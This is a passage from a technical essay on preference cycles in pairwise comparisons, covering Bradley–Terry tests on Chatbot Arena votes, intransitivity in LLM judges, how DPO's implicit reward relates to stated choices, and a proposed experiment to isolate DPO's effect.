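Many datasets record one verdict per pair, and these verdicts can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences do not. If the verdicts on three responses A, B and C are independent, the probability of observing a cycle is P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) + P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

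| True preferences between three responses | Chance that single verdicts form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Indifference in every pair | 25% |
| Bradley–Terry, neighbors at 0.6 | 22% |
| A fixed ranking, with the favorite at 0.8 in every pair | 16% |
| Ranked example | 6% |
| Cycle example | 52% |

The 16% row corresponds to a realistic level of noise for one person. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people picked the same side again 68% of the time, as we would expect if each verdict favored the preferred response with probability 0.8. With that much noise, a person with a perfectly consistent ranking would appear to have cyclic preferences in about one triple in six.

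Repeated verdicts on the same triple can show whether cycles come from noise alone or also from intransitive preferences. The probability of a cycle in one direction, divided by the probability of a cycle in the other, equals e raised to the loop sum. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions are equally likely, however noisy the verdicts are. In the cycle example, one direction is 64 times as likely as the other. Frequent cycles are therefore compatible with Bradley–Terry unless one direction is consistently more common than the other.

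### Human votes

Xing tested Bradley–Terry on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. He dropped ties, which were 31% of the total, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. He then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

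He then measured the cyclic share, the part of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes, that score differences cannot fit, and found it was 4.2%. To see how much of that could be due to noise, he fitted a Bradley–Terry model, simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it, and measured the cyclic share in each. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

The Arena votes depart from Bradley–Terry by a statistically significant but very small amount. After a rough correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison. In the evenly sampled cycle example, the loss is 0.28 bits, about 200 times as much. A cycle in which each response beat the next 52% of the time would produce a similarly small loss to that in the Arena votes.

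A cyclic share above zero does not imply a cycle. With all pairs weighted equally, the ranked example has a cyclic share of 10%, more than twice that of the Arena votes, even though it has a clear order. After accounting for how many loops of three models he examined, Xing found none that stood out.

Xing concludes that no scalar score can generate these votes, but his simulations rule out only scores that follow the logistic formula. The Rao–Kupper model also gives each response one score, and its loop sums become non-zero when ties are dropped, as they were here. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). He attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes, but dropping ties could also have contributed to the original excess.

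This test compares chatbots by win rates averaged over many prompts and voters. DPO's restriction applies to responses to a single prompt, and averaging can hide cycles among those responses or create cycles that no single prompt has. If A, B and C form a cycle on one prompt and the reverse cycle on another, all three pairs tie on average. Datasets with only two responses per prompt, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, can't show whether such cycles exist, because a cycle needs at least three responses.

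Studies of individual people give little reason to expect frequent cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found human choices, including moral judgments, to be transitive once the statistical model allows for variation between repeated choices. A person's choices may vary because they make errors in applying one ranking or because they shift between several rankings. Shifts between rankings could still produce cycles in pooled data, as with the three friends.

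### Verdicts by language models

Language models supply many of the labels used in preference training, and researchers can have them compare every pair of responses to a prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this for the instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They presented each pair in both orders, called the judge twice for each order, and averaged the probabilities it gave each response. They counted the instructions on which the judge's verdicts on a given triple of models were intransitive.

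Later studies used other material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compares long-form answers. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses responses from the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 datasets.

| Judge | Material | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |
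| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% |
| Several judges | Summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 | 10.8% |

These rates are not directly comparable. *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as untestable if the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. Among the remaining triples, verdicts chosen by coin flip would form a cycle 50% of the time, compared with 25% among all triples. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* counts every case in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, which could include ties between A and C.

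GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate is close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Xu and colleagues found that on more than 96% of instructions, its verdict on at least one of the three pairs changed with the order in which the responses were shown. Its cycles therefore mostly show that it could not tell the responses apart. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent. Its rate depended on how close the compared models were in quality, ranging from 4.0% in two sets that included a clearly weaker model to 8.5% for three models of similar quality.

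Presentation order does not explain all of the intransitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo also gave some intransitive verdicts on instructions where none of its three preferences changed with the order. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but increased the number of intransitive verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when responses are close in quality, like the reader who sometimes judges by accuracy and sometimes by clarity.

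Averages can also hide a few very inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, although the average share of cyclic triples never exceeded 4.1%. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so even a low rate can produce cycles in many documents. On the worst document, the judge Mistral Small was cyclic on 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%). Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight items is 20.

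Most of these cycles seem to involve close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties accounted for 85–90% of transitivity violations. Sources disagree about whether more capable judges are more consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding more intransitivity in weaker judges, but the work cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that inconsistency doesn't fall steadily as judges become more capable.

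GPT-4-Turbo's results give a rough idea of what a scalar score could lose. When the comparisons among three responses form a cycle, any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of them. If 4.0% to 8.5% of triples are cyclic, the best possible ranking would disagree with the judge on at least 1.3% to 2.8% of comparisons, and need not disagree on any others. Some of those disagreements would be over responses that are almost equally good.

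The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged win rates over instructions for 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo judging every pair in both orders. But only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which model served as the fixed opponent for all the others. This dependence on the choice of opponent also affects DPO and IPO, through μ.

Some data collection methods rule out cycles. If a judge rates each response once and developers label the higher-rated response as preferred, the labels must be transitive because numbers are ordered. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting ratings into comparisons could introduce new intransitivity, but this would require the ratings to change between comparisons. So a dataset built from fixed ratings may contain no cycles even if the same judge would produce them when comparing responses directly.

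### Implicit reward and stated choice

DPO's implicit reward satisfies Bradley–Terry for responses to the same prompt. A user who asks a DPO-trained model which of two responses is better gets a different quantity. Let x be the original prompt, and let x_AB be a new prompt that contains x, responses A and B, and the question of which is better. If the allowed answers are "first" and "second", the stated log-odds of A over B are

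c(A, B) = log π(first | x_AB) − log π(second | x_AB).

Comparing B with C requires another prompt, x_BC, and comparing C with A requires a third. No term in the DPO loss links the answers to these three prompts. Each prompt has only two answers, so DPO's transitivity within a prompt imposes no constraint. The three stated log-odds can therefore add up to any number.

Reversing the order of the responses also creates a new prompt, so c(B, A) need not equal −c(A, B). Any difference between the two is the order effect that judges show. Combining both orders removes this effect, but cycles can still occur.

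DPO can teach a model to state cyclic preferences. Suppose developers train it on the three questions, with the answers as the responses, and 80% of labels favor A over B, B over C and C over A. If the reference policy gives both answers to each question equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy gives each majority answer 80% of the time, as in the cycle example. With β = 0.1, it gives the majority answer almost every time. The same policy's implicit rewards still rank A, B and C transitively as responses to x. In effect, the questions turn the policy into a preference model that takes both responses as input.

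Developers normally apply DPO to ordinary prompts. Since one network answers every prompt, this training can also change the model's verdicts, but the loss doesn't determine how. The verdicts may move towards the implicit reward's ordering, keep the original model's inconsistencies, or develop new ones.

Researchers can measure both quantities in the same model. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, calculates implicit rewards from a DPO-trained model and its reference policy. In one set of results, the implicit rewards from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.38, compared with 69.97 for a dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. However, these scores compare the implicit rewards with the benchmark's answers, not with the DPO model's own verdicts.

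*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model's internal reward models to agree with each other, partly by prompting the model to choose the better of two responses. Training these choices to match a scalar score should make them more transitive, but DPO's loss doesn't require them to match.

### Tests of models' stated preferences

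Researchers often study a language model's preferences by asking it many pairwise questions and fitting one score per option. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with a Thurstonian model, which adds normally distributed noise to each score. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object that such models treat every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. A model that fits well on average can still leave systematic inconsistencies unexplained.

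Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

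Their statistical test compares the observed violations of strong transitivity with those that would arise if every probability were the same increasing function of a score difference. The observed violations were larger in nearly all combinations of model and task, and preferences remained significantly intransitive when wording and order stayed fixed. This rules out a much wider class of score models than a test of Bradley–Terry alone would. But strong transitivity can fail without a cycle, as it does in the ranked example, so the test does not measure how common cycles are.

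To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several rankings, and they fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On the runaway-car choices, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for human respondents and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They interpret multiple rankings as a sign of plural preferences, but at least some of the rankings must come from errors of knowledge or reasoning, because OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on city populations, where there is one correct order. The highest figures are also uncertain, because the method recovered simulated rankings less accurately when there were five of them.

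Wasson and colleagues tested mixtures more directly. They gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as causing emotional harm or betraying a group, and asked which was worse. Each model judged 12 sets, and each set compared seven moral principles in all 21 possible pairs. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers from the first token, so they didn't need to sample repeatedly. They then applied three criteria to each of the 60 sets.

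| Criterion | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the more probable choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with at least 90% of the probability in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result is stronger evidence of order than it may appear, because only 0.24% of sets would fit a ranking if a coin flip decided the more probable choice in each of the 21 pairs. A single reversed pair can make a set fail, so each of the 24 failures could involve only a few cycles.

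A set of choice probabilities can agree with a single ranking about which option in each pair is chosen more often, even when no mixture of rankings can reproduce the probabilities themselves. If X beats Y with probability 0.9, Y beats Z with 0.9 and X beats Z with 0.55, the ranking is X, Y, Z. But the probabilities of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X add up to 2.25, and under a mixture of fixed rankings that sum can't exceed 2. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit has the same limit, however many rankings it contains. It may still predict choices better than a single ranking, but it could not exactly reproduce most of the sets that Wasson and colleagues collected.

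Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging over all 12 sets hid this instability. Four of the five models then fit both a single ranking and a mixture, although Gemini had not fit a mixture in any individual set. The models answered without first reasoning at length, so the results may not apply to models that do.

### Isolating DPO's effect

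Finished models such as these have been through several stages of training, so their choices can't show what DPO contributed. Two studies from October 2026 come closer to isolating its effect by comparing checkpoints. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different sequences of supervised training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. It used an agreement score to place each version between Republican and Democratic positions. This could show how DPO moves a preference, but a single score can't reveal a cycle, which requires comparisons between at least three options.

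*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures preferences over the same 500 items before and after KTO, and after supervised training. Its analysis covers all 124,750 possible pairs for each model, but the models compared only 12,500. The fitted probabilities come from a Thurstonian model with one score per item, so they are transitive by construction. Any cycles would be visible only in the original comparisons.

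None of these results isolates DPO's effect on transitivity. An experiment could isolate it by training several copies of one supervised checkpoint on the same prompts. Before and after training, researchers would take new prompts with several responses each, ask the model to compare every pair of responses in both orders, and record the log-probabilities of its answers. They would also calculate each response's implicit reward. The copies would differ as follows.

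| Training | Implicit reward for A, B and C | Stated choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero for all | Baseline |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | Transitive | Control for extra training |
| DPO on responses, with ranked labels | Transitive, close to the labels | Unknown |
| DPO on responses, with evenly sampled cyclic labels | Equal at the optimum | Unknown |
| DPO on the comparison questions, with cyclic labels | Transitive | Can reproduce the cycle |

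If DPO with ranked labels reduced cycles more than supervised training did, and the remaining verdicts agreed more often with the implicit reward, this would suggest that the reward's transitivity carries over to the model's stated choices. If cycles became rarer without closer agreement, DPO might only have improved the model's judgment. Training a version on comparison questions would test whether the network can learn a cycle.

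Researchers would need to report both the number of cycles and the size of the loop sums, because if DPO doubled every stated log-odds, the loop sums would double while the number of cycles stayed the same. The expected effect may also be small, which would require a large sample. Detecting a fall in cyclic triples from 8% to 6%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 2,500 independent triples in each condition. Triples that share a prompt are not independent, so the experiment would need many prompts, not just many responses to a few.
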